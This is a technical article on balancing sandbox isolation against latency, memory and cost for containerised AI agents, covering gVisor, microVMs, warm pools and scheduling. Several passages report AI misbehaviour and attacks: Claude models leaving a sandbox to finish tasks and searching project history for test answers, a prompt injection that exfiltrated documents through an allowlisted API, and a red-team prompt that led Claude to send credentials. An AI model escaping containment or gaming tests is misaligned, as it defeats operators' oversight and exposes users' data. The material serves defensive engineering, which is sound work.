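# Balancing agent escape protection against system performance in containerised deployments

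## Containers, agent escapes and the cost of protection

An AI agent is a program that connects a language model to tools, such as a command line, a file system or a web browser, so that the model can carry out tasks. Operators usually run agent-written code in a container. A container is a group of processes that has a restricted view of a machine but shares its operating-system kernel (the core program that manages memory, files and hardware) with other processes. A container limits the harm that a mistaken or hijacked agent can do, but it can fail. An agent escape occurs when an agent gains access outside the boundary its operator set, whether to the host machine, other workloads or outside networks.

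Operators can make escapes rarer or less harmful by adding isolation layers, such as system-call filters or virtual machines, that limit what a workload can reach. Every layer adds some overhead in time, processing, memory or money, and a strict layer may also block legitimate work. To balance protection against performance, operators have to decide how much overhead to accept, for which agents, and at what point in a run.

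### The agent loop and the container's place in it

OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the cycle at the centre of Codex, the company's coding agent. The software puts the user's request into a prompt and sends it to the model. If the model outputs a tool call, such as a command to run a test suite, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This can happen many times in one turn of conversation before the model produces a message for the user and the loop stops. OpenAI notes that the main output is often the code that the tool calls have written or edited on the machine, rather than the closing message. Containment concentrates on the tool calls because the model's text changes nothing until a program acts on it.

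*Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026), a study of how agents use computing resources, distinguishes two kinds of container. Orchestration containers receive users' requests, coordinate the model calls and keep each request's memory, while tool containers run the tools. Question-answering and web-search agents can send calls from many requests to one shared tool container. Coding agents commonly get a separate tool container for each request, because each request builds up its own files and running state and would otherwise interfere with other requests. A coding service with 500 requests in progress must therefore start, allocate memory to and protect about 500 tool containers.

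The agent loop can run inside or outside the container. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* explains that when everything runs in one container, the container has to start before the model can begin, the agent runs beside the operator's credentials, and a container crash ends the run. Anthropic's Managed Agents service separates the harness, the program that calls the model, from the sandbox where code executes. Anthropic describes the engineering behind this change in *Scaling Managed Agents*. *The Plumbing Wars*, by trilogyai, reports that the median wait for the model's first output fell by roughly 60% because sessions no longer waited for containers to start.

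Anthropic made a similar change in Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for general office work, after finding that the whole application became unusable if its virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes the loss of security as minimal, since the virtual machine still controls the files and network that the agent's code can reach. However, the older design had the advantage that no process outside the virtual machine had the authority to grant an exception.

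### The parts of a container

*NIST Guidance on Application Container Security* (Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2017), a bulletin from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explains that a container's image should hold only the programs and libraries an application needs, while the host's kernel supplies the rest. A container is therefore a set of ordinary processes that the Linux kernel restricts in several ways, rather than a small computer.

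Namespaces restrict what processes can see. According to the Linux man page *namespaces(7)*, a namespace wraps a system-wide resource so that the processes within it appear to have their own instance. For example, processes in separate network namespaces have separate addresses and ports, even on the same machine.

Control groups, or cgroups, are groups of processes whose use of memory, processor time and other resources the kernel can limit and monitor, according to the Linux man-pages' *cgroups(7)*. The kernel slows down a container that approaches its processor limit, as Kubernetes' *Pods* explains, but it kills processes when a container exceeds its memory limit. A processor limit can slow a container even when the machine has spare capacity.

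According to the Linux man-pages' *capabilities(7)*, a superuser process on a traditional Unix system bypasses all of the kernel's permission checks, while any other process is subject to all of them. Since version 2.2, Linux has divided the superuser's privileges into separate units called capabilities, so an operator can grant a container one of them and withhold the rest.

System-call filters limit which requests a process can make to the kernel, for instance to open a file or start another process. The Linux mechanism for this is called seccomp. Chandramouli and colleagues recommend a list of allowed calls fitted to the type of application. Kubernetes' *Restrict a Container's Syscalls with seccomp* warns that identifying the privileges a workload requires can be difficult. This is probably harder for a coding agent than for a web server, since the agent writes new programs during the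 run and may need a call that it never made in testing.

The host's kernel both enforces all of these restrictions and handles the container's system calls, so a flaw in it may let a process bypass all of them at once. Stronger isolation adds a layer between the container and the host's kernel. A user-space kernel such as gVisor handles the container's system calls itself, so few reach the host. A microVM is a small virtual machine that has its own kernel, starts quickly and uses little memory.

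Whether an operator needs a separate kernel depends on the attacks it expects. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, written for developers whose agents might read a malicious file, recommends a separate kernel but does not require one. It does require limits on outbound network access, on writing outside the agent's workspace and on writing to configuration files. NVIDIA insists that the operating system enforce these limits, because an application can inspect a tool call before it runs but cannot control the further processes that the tool starts. Microsoft's documentation is stricter about Kubernetes clusters shared by customers who may be hostile, and advises operators to trust only a hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines. Many agent services face both malicious files and hostile customers.

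Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines, wraps one or more containers in a pod. The containers in a pod share a network address and can share storage. Each pod runs on a node, which the Kubernetes documentation page *Nodes* defines as a physical or virtual machine. Pods on one node normally share its kernel, so an agent that escapes to the node may threaten every other pod there.

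### How boundaries fail, and where the danger comes from

The classic failure is that the workload reaches the host. NIST's longer guide, which Optiv quotes, uses "container escape" for cases where malicious software can attack other containers and the host operating system. Software flaws and careless configuration can both cause this. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes 2025 tests of two proprietary agent products. The tests found that one product had a container with no outbound network limits, little system-call filtering and data that persisted between sessions. Two products are too few to estimate how common these weaknesses are.

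A workload can also reach a forbidden destination through a service it is allowed to use. An egress allowlist, the list of network destinations a workload may contact, is rarely empty. Cowork's had to include Anthropic's own API because the product cannot function without it. An outside party then showed Anthropic that hidden instructions in a file could lead Claude to send a user's documents through that API to an attacker's account. The network check allowed the traffic because its destination was on the list. Anthropic concluded that allowing an address grants access to every function available there, and it now accepts Cowork traffic to the API only when it carries the session's own credential.

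An agent can also misuse access that the operator gave it deliberately. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic persuaded an employee to run a prompt that looked like routine setup work but included a request to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 attempts. It used only the employee's own access, so this was hardly an escape by the definition above, and a microVM with the same files and network access would not have prevented it. Keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach or blocking the outbound request would have. A separate kernel protects the host but offers very little protection against a permissive allowlist or a misplaced credential.

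Anthropic sorts the dangers by origin. User misuse can be malicious or careless, as when a person tells the agent to run a destructive command without understanding it. Model misbehaviour is harmful action that nobody requested. Anthropic has seen Claude models leave a sandbox to complete a task, and search a project's history for the answers to a coding test. External attackers work through tools, files or the network, often by prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions in text it should treat only as data. These origins can combine, as in the February exercise, where the attacker worked through an innocent employee. The checks on the model had nothing unusual to detect because the instruction came from the user.

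Better models remove only part of the problem. In Anthropic's experience, more capable models make fewer plain errors but are better at finding routes around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. On one benchmark for prompt injection, attackers succeed against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts and in 5–6% of cases after 100 adaptive attempts. This is a strong result, but it does not guarantee that an attack will fail. Training mostly makes failures less likely, while limits on the environment cap the blast radius of a failure, whatever its cause. The blast radius is the most damage an agent could do with everything it can reach. For example, an agent cannot leak a credential that is kept outside its sandbox.

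### Measuring what protection costs

Latency is the time a service takes to respond, and throughput is the number of requests it handles in a given time. Start-up time is the wait before a new container or virtual machine can run code. Density is the number of workloads that fit on one machine.

All of these costs matter more for agents than is commonly assumed. *AgentCgroup* (2026) measured coding agents in sandboxed containers on 144 tasks and found that tool calls and start-up took 55–60% of the total time, while the model took 40–45%, so a slower container lengthens the larger part of the wait. Memory, not processor capacity, limited how many agents could share a machine, and demand for it came in bursts of up to 15.4 times the average. An isolation layer that takes a fixed amount of memory for each agent can therefore reduce how many agents fit on a machine, even if it doesn't slow any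 request.

A service-level objective is a stated performance target, such as 99% of requests finishing within three seconds. The 99th-percentile latency is the time within which 99% of requests finish. Google's *Service Level Objectives* recommends percentiles for such targets because an average can hide the slowest requests. In its example, a typical request takes about 50 milliseconds, but 5% of requests take twenty times as long.

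Suppose a service handles 1,000 requests, of which 995 take one second and five take four seconds. It meets the three-second objective. The operator is considering two protections. One adds 40 milliseconds to every request. The other delays only ten of the one-second requests, which each wait an extra four seconds for a new sandbox.

| | Average | 99th percentile | Finished within 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
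| No added protection | 1.015 s | 1.00 s | 99.5% |
| 40 ms on every request | 1.055 s | 1.04 s | 99.5% |
| 4 s on ten requests | 1.055 s | 4.00 s | 98.5% |

Both protections raise the average by about 4%, but only the second makes the service miss its objective. Google calls the permitted rate of misses an error budget. Here the budget was ten late requests in a thousand. The service was already using five, and the sandbox waits added ten more. The agent loop can make this worse. If each tool call has an independent 1% chance of a long wait, about 18% of tasks with twenty tool calls will include at least one long wait.

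Protection can also burden users with interruptions, which stronger containment can reduce. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval before each risky action. Users approved roughly 93% of the prompts and became less attentive as the prompts accumulated. After Anthropic added an operating-system sandbox in which the agent could work freely, prompts fell by 84%.

### One setting or several

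The simplest policy gives every agent the same containment. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10,000 agents run at once and each machine holds 100 of them under light containment or 80 under strong containment. Light containment for every agent needs 100 machines but leaves the most sensitive work exposed. Strong containment raises the total to 125 machines, and most of the extra capacity goes to containing agents that could do little harm. If only 500 agents handle sensitive data, using strong containment for those and light containment for the rest takes 102 machines.

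The saving depends on picking the right 500. If the operator misjudges fifty of them and runs them under the light setting, the service still needs 102 machines and the performance charts show no problem. The operator can see the cost of overprotecting a harmless agent in the bill, but may not notice that a dangerous one is underprotected until it causes damage. Grouping workloads into risk tiers makes the judgement more orderly, but someone still has to decide how risky each workload is.

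An operator can also correct a judgement about containment while the agent runs. In a graduated response, the operator or an automatic system chooses from a set of increasingly restrictive actions according to the estimated risk. This cannot simply replace the starting level of containment, which is in force before any warning sign appears, because some protections are hard to add late. Kubernetes lets an operator change a running pod's processor and memory limits or shorten its remaining time, but changing its security settings requires a replacement pod. Replacing the pod while a coding agent is halfway through a task can lose the old container's files and running state. Withdrawing access is easier if the operator has prepared for it. For example, Cowork's virtual machine receives a limited credential for each session, which can lapse without affecting the user's own.

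The starting level of protection also affects how well a later response can work. When companies evaluated Cowork, their security teams asked why their monitoring software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine. The isolation that contained Claude also kept that software out. Anthropic's remedy was to provide event logs that administrators retrieve afterwards, which Anthropic says is not the same as live monitoring.

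## Measuring and reducing the cost of isolation

An isolation layer can slow an agent when its program makes a system call, reads a file or opens a network connection, and when its sandbox starts. The slowdown is not proportional to the layer's strength. Some layers do not affect most system calls but slow large transfers, while others start slowly and then run at nearly full speed.

The published tests used different machines and workloads, so figures can be compared within a test but rarely between tests. The widely cited measurements of gVisor and of Firecracker, a program for running microVMs, date from 2019 and 2020. Both programs have changed a lot since then, so those figures are out of date.

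### Process sandboxes and ordinary containers

A process sandbox restricts an ordinary program on the host without giving it its own image or machine. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes one for developers' workstations. The program's system calls go straight to the host's kernel, which checks them against a filter. When the program reads a file, the kernel also checks the path against a list fixed before the program started. The kernel can check a network connection in the same way if the rule concerns only a port number. If the rule names a particular destination, the kernel pauses the call and hands it to a supervisor, a separate trusted process that checks the address and makes the connection for the program. Starting the sandbox only requires creating a process and installing the rules.

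Wang and Zheng tested Sandlock on a workstation with a six-core AMD Ryzen 5 5500U processor and 8 GB of memory. A trivial command took about 6 milliseconds in Sandlock, which added about 5 of them. Docker took about 44 times as long, or roughly a quarter of a second. The difference matters for an agent that runs dozens of short commands a minute and starts a new sandbox for each.

A sustained-load test ran the in-memory database Redis with 50 clients and 100,000 requests. Redis handled 75,200 write requests a second under Sandlock and 75,500 with no sandbox, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. The 99th-percentile latency was 0.51 milliseconds with Sandlock and 0.49 without. However, this test used Sandlock's default fixed rules, which the kernel mostly enforces alone. When the supervisor had to handle every message, a 256-byte exchange between two sandboxed programs took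 55 microseconds instead of 20. The extra 35 microseconds would be negligible for an agent waiting a second for a model, but would add 3.5 seconds to a test suite that exchanged 100,000 small messages with a local database.

An ordinary container's system calls pass through a filter before the host's kernel handles them. Its file reads pass through a layered file system, which combines the image's read-only files with the container's own changes, and its connections pass through a separate network namespace. Most of the extra work happens at start-up, when the container software prepares the image and the namespaces.

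In the Redis test, Docker reached only about 76% of the throughput of the unsandboxed database, with roughly three times the 99th-percentile latency. Wang and Zheng do not explain this surprisingly large loss, but the container's network setup may be the cause. Docker was as fast as the bare machine in their small-message test, so a similar loss cannot be assumed for other services.

Sandlock is fast partly because it leaves the host's kernel exposed. Wang and Zheng do not intend it to withstand attacks that exploit kernel flaws, and they recommend a microVM for services shared by hostile customers.

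### User-space kernels

Sentry, gVisor's user-space kernel, intercepts every system call, so a program that makes many small calls goes through this extra step many times. File reads also go through gVisor, and network connections use gVisor's own networking code. At start-up, the host must launch Sentry as well as the container.

*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) gives recent figures from a healthcare technology company whose nine agents use the OpenClaw framework and call Claude models through Amazon's cloud. Maiti puts gVisor's overhead at 2–5 milliseconds for opening a network connection and 20–40% for reading files sequentially. Maiti considers the connection delay negligible because the model takes 500–3,000 milliseconds to respond. The slower file reads matter little in this fleet because the model does not wait for them.

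These figures are approximate, and Maiti does not name the hardware or the test method. The paper's outline also calls the Kubernetes design that includes gVisor a "target architecture", so it is unclear how much of the fleet's 90-day deployment the figures reflect. They are good enough for a first estimate. But the argument about slow models does not apply to coding agents, because *AgentCgroup* found that tool calls and start-up took more than half of a coding agent's time.

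### MicroVMs

A program in a microVM sends its system calls to the microVM's own kernel, which handles most of them without involving the host. Operations that need a real device still reach the host. If file data is not already in the microVM's memory, its kernel requests the data from a virtual disk, and the host supplies it. Network connections normally leave through a virtual network card. A microVM takes longer to start than a process because it has to boot a kernel, and the host's monitoring tools show less of what happens inside it.

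Ghosh (2026), in *Tracekit Box*, describes a stricter design that runs each job in a Firecracker microVM with no network card. The agent's connections travel over a direct channel to a proxy on the host, which looks up each address, checks it and then connects. If the destination is not on the egress allowlist, the connection can wait up to two minutes for a person's approval, far longer than any delay from the virtual machine itself. Ghosh's full test on a real machine took 28.5 seconds, but that included downloading an image and running 13 checks as well as booting the microVM, so it is not a measure of boot time. For boot time alone, Ghosh cites a figure in the low hundreds of milliseconds from earlier work on Firecracker.

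The memory that isolation uses is often a more serious problem than the time it adds. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform on which the AI company DeepSeek trains and tests its agents. One machine in production has run at least 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs without trouble. These figures don't measure relative overhead, because the two kinds of sandbox ran different tasks and neither number is a limit. DeepSeek's containers also run inside larger virtual machines for extra protection. Still, Huang and colleagues identify two ways microVMs waste memory. The host and the microVM may each keep a copy of the same file data, and a microVM does not return memory it has finished with unless the operator configures it to.

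Published start-up times need careful reading. Wang and Zheng compare several kinds of sandbox in a table, but their own timing test covers only Sandlock and Docker.

| Sandbox | Measured by Wang and Zheng | Only listed by them |
|---|---|---|
| Sandlock | about 6 ms | |
| Docker, run with root privileges | about 44 times Sandlock's time | |
| Docker, run without root privileges | | about 300 ms |
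| Firejail or Bubblewrap (process sandboxes) | | about 30 ms |
| gVisor | | about 200 ms |
| Firecracker microVM | | about 100 ms |

In the listed figures, a microVM starts sooner than a container, but Huang and colleagues report that microVMs start more slowly than containers on DeepSeek's platform. Which starts sooner probably depends on what each figure includes, such as preparing a disk or waiting until the first command can run.

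### Paying for two layers

An operator who already uses a microVM may hope to save money by leaving out other protections. Red Hat tested this idea in *Why your AI agent needs two sandboxes* (2026) by running the same coding agent in three configurations on OpenShift 4.21, its version of Kubernetes. The first used Kata Containers, which puts each container in a small virtual machine. The second used an ordinary container with NVIDIA's OpenShell, which restricts the agent's file access and system calls and checks its outbound connections against a policy. The third used both Kata and OpenShell.

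Red Hat then tested two attacks. One tried to send the agent's private settings to an outside listener, and the other used a known kernel flaw to affect a neighbouring container. The virtual machine alone stopped only the kernel attack, OpenShell alone stopped only the data leak, and the two together stopped both attacks.

Red Hat tested only two attacks and chose one to suit each product. Still, the result fits the earlier point that a separate kernel and limits on outbound access protect against different dangers. Red Hat published no speed or memory figures, so an operator who needs both layers should measure them together, since their overheads may add up or both layers may slow the same operation.

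### A separate virtual machine for the supervisor

If an agent takes over the machine that runs its supervisor, it may be able to change the rules or erase the logs. To prevent this, *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) places the agent and the supervisor in separate confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor protects even from the host's operating system.

The agent's system calls go to the kernel in its own virtual machine. The supervisor's virtual machine controls the disk and checks each file request it receives, but the agent's machine can reread data already in its own memory. The supervisor also opens every outside connection and relays the data. Two virtual machines must start instead of one, and the task times below exclude the time this takes.

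Abdollahi and colleagues built a prototype on a Radxa Rock 5B+, a small Arm board that only approximates the confidential hardware they have in mind. Their baseline was a single confidential virtual machine that held both the agent and the supervisor. The results therefore include the overhead of separating the two, but not that of moving from an ordinary container to a confidential virtual machine.

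Most file operations slowed by no more than 14%, and rereading data from memory by less than 1%. Small messages became slightly faster, with a 64-byte round trip taking 30.9 microseconds instead of 35.3, but the round trip for 256 KB more than doubled, and socket throughput fell by 51–70%. The paper's summary reports file-system losses under 15%, but that figure excludes writes that must reach the disk before the program continues, which databases commonly use. For those writes, throughput fell by 35% and the median wait rose to 2.5 times the baseline.

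The effect on whole tasks was smaller. Abdollahi and colleagues ran OpenClaw on 12 tasks, six times each, calling its model over the internet. Under Airlock, the average task took 91.4 seconds instead of 85.7, an increase of 7%. Local work, such as shell commands and file access, took 33% longer, but the model accounted for more than 70% of total time. Some of the local slowdown may come from how the test divided the board's processors and memory. The baseline agent shared three virtual processors and 3 GB of memory with its supervisor, while the agent under Airlock had two processors and 2 GB to itself.

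### From a slower operation to a slower task

The Airlock results show why a layer's worst percentage says little about how long users will wait. The effect on a step depends on how much of the step consists of the slowed operation:

**added time = sum over operations of (baseline time × fractional overhead) + fixed costs**

An operation that takes 40% longer has a fractional overhead of 0.4. Fixed overhead, such as the time taken to start a sandbox or open a connection, does not grow with the length of the operation.

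In a hypothetical step that takes 2,320 milliseconds, the model takes 2,000, file work takes 100, and other work takes 220. If a user-space kernel slows the file work by 40% and adds 5 milliseconds to one connection, the step takes 100 × 0.4 + 5 = 45 milliseconds longer, an increase of 1.9%. If the step also has to wait 200 milliseconds for a new sandbox to start, the added time rises to 245 milliseconds, or 10.6%, and the start-up wait is more than four times the rest of the added time.

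If a build step takes 5,000 milliseconds and spends 4,000 of them on file work, the same 40% slowdown in file work adds 1,600 milliseconds, or 32%, even without a cold start. An operator who tested only the first step would badly underestimate the overhead for an agent that compiles software all day.

The formula roughly reproduces the Airlock result. Local work took 15.5 seconds of the 85.7-second baseline task. A 33% slowdown there adds about 5 seconds, or 6% of the total, compared with a measured increase of 7%. The difference came from the model and remote tools, whose times vary from run to run.

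The estimate assumes that the operations run one after another and that agents do not compete for the machine's resources. If a sandbox starts while the model is still writing, some or all of its start-up time does not add to the user's wait. If many agents compete for the same disk, each file operation may slow down far more than it did in a test with one agent. The formula gives only an average, so it cannot be used to predict the 99th percentile.

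### Starting sandboxes before agents need them

Start-up can be the largest source of overhead, so it makes sense to reduce it before weakening any protection. One way is to keep a warm pool, which is a set of sandboxes started in advance. In the 2,320-millisecond example, a ready sandbox reduces the overhead from 10.6% to 1.9%. The isolation layer stays the same, but the idle sandboxes use memory.

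*SpecBox* (Zhang, Wo and colleagues, 2026) measured start-up times for 32 kinds of tool sandbox. Most took 2–4 seconds, and the heaviest took up to about 20. These times are much longer than in the earlier table because they include starting the tool's own software as well as the container.

SpecBox tries to start only the sandboxes that an agent will probably need. It scans the model's output for words associated with each tool, while a slower check compares the meaning of the text with descriptions of the tools. Either check can start a sandbox before the model finishes writing. SpecBox also predicts the next step from records of past runs. For example, an agent that has just searched for papers will often read a document next. Finally, SpecBox reuses the results of similar earlier calls and moves large files through shared memory.

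In tests with many simultaneous agents, SpecBox reduced 99th-percentile latency by up to 2.9 times compared with starting each sandbox on demand. Its peak memory use was 45.9% lower than when every sandbox was kept running. The latency figure does not show a speedup over sandboxes that were already running. The latency gain comes from the whole system, which reuses results as well as starting sandboxes early.

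Wrongly predicting that a sandbox will be needed wastes memory and processor time, and Zhang and colleagues warn that too many wrong predictions can exhaust the host's memory. Reusing an earlier result is also risky, because two requests may look alike but need different answers.

Warm pools work best when many tasks can use the same sandbox. At DeepSeek, the median container image served only three sandboxes within a task, and the median microVM image served one. Huang and colleagues point out that preparing such images early only shifts the work, because the machine still has to transfer and store each one. They instead load parts of an image as the agent needs them. This works because, in the images they sampled, programs read only 4–13% of the data.

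A test of loading image files on demand ran 8,192 containers on a ten-machine cluster, using tasks from real agent evaluations. The containers ran inside virtual machines that each had 192 hardware threads and 512 GB of memory. Loading on demand finished the work in about 35 minutes, while downloading complete images first took more than an hour. It also reduced the data written to each machine's disk by about 57%. The drawback is that a running sandbox still depends on shared storage, since it may have to fetch a file it has not used before.

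DeepSeek runs short, self-contained jobs in containers that it has already used for other jobs, with only a "best-effort" clean-up in between. Reuse avoids start-up almost entirely, but Huang and colleagues give it the lowest isolation rating on their platform. An operator can keep the original protection by filling the warm pool with fresh sandboxes started early and discarding each one after its task.

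### Snapshots and shared memory

A snapshot is a saved copy of a sandbox's files and often its memory. The operator can start new sandboxes from it or return an existing one to an earlier state. DeepSeek's agents use snapshots to prepare environments for other agents, so each new run does not have to install the same software.

A snapshot also copies anything left behind by mistake. DeepSeek removes leftover data before saving an environment, because otherwise an agent might find the answers to its own test. A credential left in a snapshot would reach every sandbox made from it.

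Saving and restoring snapshots can be quick if the system stores only what has changed. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, reports that DeltaBox, which works this way, does either in under ten milliseconds. The survey doesn't give the hardware or workload for this figure, so it shows that fast snapshots are possible, but operators can't use it to predict the speed of their own systems. Restoring a snapshot, however fast, can undo changes to files and memory but cannot recall a message the agent has already sent.

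Snapshots can also free memory. When DeepSeek pauses a training job, it saves each microVM's state and shuts the microVM down, then restores it when the next request arrives. Huang and colleagues did not include this feature in their performance tests, so the delay on resuming is unknown.

They tested two ways to save memory in microVMs that keep running, using a real agent-training workload on servers with 192 processor cores and 1.5 TB of memory. The first lets microVMs on the same machine share one copy of the files in their common read-only layers. It reduced peak memory use by 40.2%, but peak processor use rose from 26.5% to 41.4%. The microVM also needs memory to track the shared storage, about 2 GB for a 128 GB disk. The second method finds file data that a microVM has not used recently and returns the memory it occupies to the host. It hardly changed peak memory use but reduced memory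 use over the whole run by 21.2%.

Huang and colleagues suggest that operators short of processor capacity may prefer to use only the second method. Sharing also needs a security check, because Red Hat's kernel attack crossed between containers through file data they shared in memory. The microVMs in DeepSeek's design share read-only files across a much stronger boundary, so the same attack may not work there. But an operator who chose microVMs to separate hostile customers should know exactly what those customers still share.

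*TideSand* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentZip, which saves memory by looking for data repeated across sandboxes and compressing it while the agents wait for the model. It begins restoring the data before the agents need it. The paper gives no measurements of AgentZip's memory savings. An agent will probably pause whenever it needs data that the system has not restored in time.

### Scheduling around the model

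Agents spend much of their time waiting for a model, and their sandboxes do little during the wait. At DeepSeek, about 90% of sandboxes used, on average, no more than 5% of the processor capacity they had requested. An operator can therefore overcommit a machine, which means running more agents than it could serve if they all worked at once. Overcommitting makes strong isolation cheaper because more agents share each machine, but the machine is overloaded when too many of them start heavy work at the same moment.

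One remedy is to give urgent work priority. DeepSeek lets background sandboxes run only when urgent ones do not need the processor. It also prevents the two kinds from using the same processor core at once, because programs that share a core slow each other down. Together, these rules reduced the slowdown of urgent tasks from 45.2% to 17.3%. However, background tasks wait longer, and some cores do less work than they could.

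TideSand goes further by controlling when each tool call can start. It places a proxy between the agent and the model. When the model's reply contains a command that could need a lot of processing, the proxy holds back that part of the reply until the machine has enough spare capacity, so the delay looks to the agent like a slow model.

To decide whether the machine has room for a heavy call, TideSand predicts that the call will use as much processor capacity as the most demanding of the sandbox's last three heavy calls. If the prediction is at least half of the sandbox's limit, TideSand reserves the full limit. The call starts only if current use, recent reservations and the new reservation total no more than 70% of the machine's processor capacity. For example, on a 100-core machine with 60 cores in use or reserved, a call that needs 8 cores would start, but one that needs 16 would wait.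 TideSand applies a similar rule to memory traffic.

TideSand also moves the memory of waiting sandboxes to disk when the machine is nearly full, and reads it back when the model replies. If the prediction is wrong and the machine becomes overloaded, TideSand can stop selected calls, restore their sandboxes from snapshots and run the calls again later.

Li and colleagues tested TideSand on an Amazon c7g.metal server with 64 Arm cores and 128 GB of memory. They replayed recorded Claude Code sessions on three sets of programming and data-analysis tasks, with two models. TideSand completed 3.8 to 10 times as many tool calls an hour as strict reservation, which sets aside each sandbox's full allowance for its whole life. In one of these tests, strict reservation left the processor 77% idle on average. Much of the gain therefore comes from avoiding the waste of strict reservation, and an operator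 who already overcommits should expect a smaller gain.

At similar throughput, TideSand kept the timing of tool calls more accurate than simpler kinds of overcommitting did. Li and colleagues counted a tool call as faithful if it took no more than 10% longer than on an uncrowded machine, and TideSand's share of faithful calls was 7–44% higher. This matters for agents that measure the speed of programs, because a crowded machine can make a good program look slow. In one set of tasks, simple overcommitting changed the final scores by 77% on average, with very large variation, while TideSand changed them by 4%.

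The side effects are modest. At most 0.44% of calls had to run again, and snapshots and repeated work used less than 2% of the processor time. The wait before a call begins is harder to judge because the accuracy measure leaves it out. A research agent that works overnight can wait in a queue, but a service with a three-second objective may not be able to. The tests used containers, so an operator would need to measure the gains again for microVMs, which take longer to save and use more memory.

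### Leaving fixed rules to the kernel

Sandlock's design suggests another way to reduce overhead. The kernel enforces rules that are the same every time, such as whether a program may read a certain folder. The supervisor handles only decisions that depend on what the program does during the run, such as which web address it requests. In Wang and Zheng's tests, a network rule based on ports alone added no delay to each message, while a rule that needed the supervisor added about 35 microseconds. Sandlock blocks any action that neither the kernel nor the supervisor can check reliably.

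An operator can apply this idea to other layers by identifying which checks need information from the run. Replacing every run-time check with a fixed rule would make the system faster but less safe, because a port rule, for example, cannot distinguish a trusted website from a hostile one on the same port. Sandlock also loses some protection by counting memory and processes in the supervisor instead of using the kernel's control groups, which Wang and Zheng acknowledge are stronger against a program that deliberately tries to exhaust the machine.

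Overhead also depends on whether the agent has to wait for each check. Airlock can record the agent's actions in an outside ledger that the agent cannot alter. Each new secure connection waits until the ledger has stored its record, which takes 259 milliseconds on average. A task opens about 15 such connections, so the waits add 3.8 seconds. File requests do not wait, because Airlock puts their records in a queue. Queuing takes about a microsecond per request and added only 0.16 seconds even to a run with 236,000 file requests. With the ledger on, the average task took 95.0 seconds, about 11% more than the baseline. An operator could reduce the waits by reusing connections. Queuing connection records as well would save more time, but the agent could then send data before the ledger had recorded the connection.

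### Measuring the cost in practice

Before timing anything, the operator should confirm that the protection is working, because a filter that fails to load will produce very good benchmark results. Wang and Zheng ran ten checks of allowed and forbidden actions before they measured Sandlock's speed.

The comparison needs the same workload under each layer, which is difficult with agents because they may solve a task differently each time. In the Airlock tests, disk-heavy tasks appeared to run 4% faster under the stronger protection, but the agent had taken an average of 7.7 steps instead of 8.7. Li and colleagues avoid this by recording a session and replaying the model's replies with their original timing, while the tools run for real. The recordings should include builds, software installation and tests in roughly the proportions that users request them. A smaller set of live runs can then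 show whether the protection changes how the agent behaves.

Next, the operator should raise the number of agents to match the busiest normal period, with the usual monitors on. A test with one agent cannot reveal competition for memory, disks or processor cores. The operator should also request new sandboxes in realistic bursts, since a single job at DeepSeek can request up to 32,000.

Operators should measure cold and warm starts separately. For a cold start, the machine should have neither the image nor its files in memory. For a warm start, the sandbox should be ready before the request arrives. The operator can then combine the results in proportion to how often each type of start occurs in the real service. A few cold starts can raise the 99th-percentile start time while barely changing the average.

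Estimating the 99th percentile takes many observations. A test of 1,000 requests has only ten results beyond it, so a few unusual delays can change the estimate. The operator should repeat the test and measure the full wait from the user's request to the final result, including any time in a queue. Recording start-up, model time, file work and network time separately also helps the operator use the formula above to find which part to improve.

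Finally, the operator should calculate the cost per completed task by adding the costs of the model, the machines and any idle warm sandboxes, then dividing by the number of tasks that finished correctly. The sandbox's share of this total varies widely. When Li and colleagues ran one set of tasks with three OpenAI models, processors and memory for the sandboxes made up 16.4% of the cost with GPT-6 Sol but 74.2% with the cheaper GPT-6 Luna. If stronger isolation doubled the sandbox bill, a task would cost about 16% more with Sol and 74% more with Luna.

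The cost per completed task includes the cost of blocking legitimate work. Suppose 1,000 attempted tasks cost $200 under light containment and 900 succeed, so each completed task costs about 22 cents. Under stronger containment, the same attempts cost $220 and 880 succeed, which comes to 25 cents each. The total cost rises by 10%, but the cost per completed task rises by 12.5%. If the 20 additional failures occurred because a system-call filter blocked a harmless build tool, correcting the filter would recover part of the added cost without removing that layer of protection.

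## Setting the starting level of containment by risk

Once an operator knows how much each isolation layer reduces performance, it can weigh that loss against the harm the layer would prevent. The operator first lists everything the workload can reach. It then estimates the worst harm the workload could do, whether anyone could undo that harm, and how likely an escape is at each available level of containment. Finally, it discards the levels that miss the service target and compares the rest by their combined performance loss and expected harm.

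Sometimes it is best not to use an agent. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the centre wrote with five partner agencies from four other countries, advises organisations to work out what could go wrong and how it would affect their operations. For repetitive tasks, it suggests also considering other solutions that may carry less risk, including dropping steps of little value.

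### From reach to expected loss

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), separates an agent's action-space, which is the range of actions its tools and permissions allow, from its autonomy, which is its freedom to decide how to pursue a goal. The list of what a workload can reach describes the action-space. It should cover files, credentials, network destinations and connected systems, and note whether the agent can only read each one or also change it. The list is hard to complete for an agent that operates a whole computer and browser, because it can do almost anything a person could do there.

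The operator then estimates the worst harm the agent could do within this reach, including harm to customers and other outsiders. Some harms, such as the leak of a medical record, are irreversible. Whether others are reversible depends partly on the operator's preparations. The operator can restore a deleted database in a few hours from a recent backup kept outside the agent's reach, but without one the data may be lost permanently.

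For each level of containment, the operator estimates the chance of an escape in a month. The rule is to choose the level with the lowest total:

**total monthly cost = protection cost + (monthly chance of escape × loss from an escape)**

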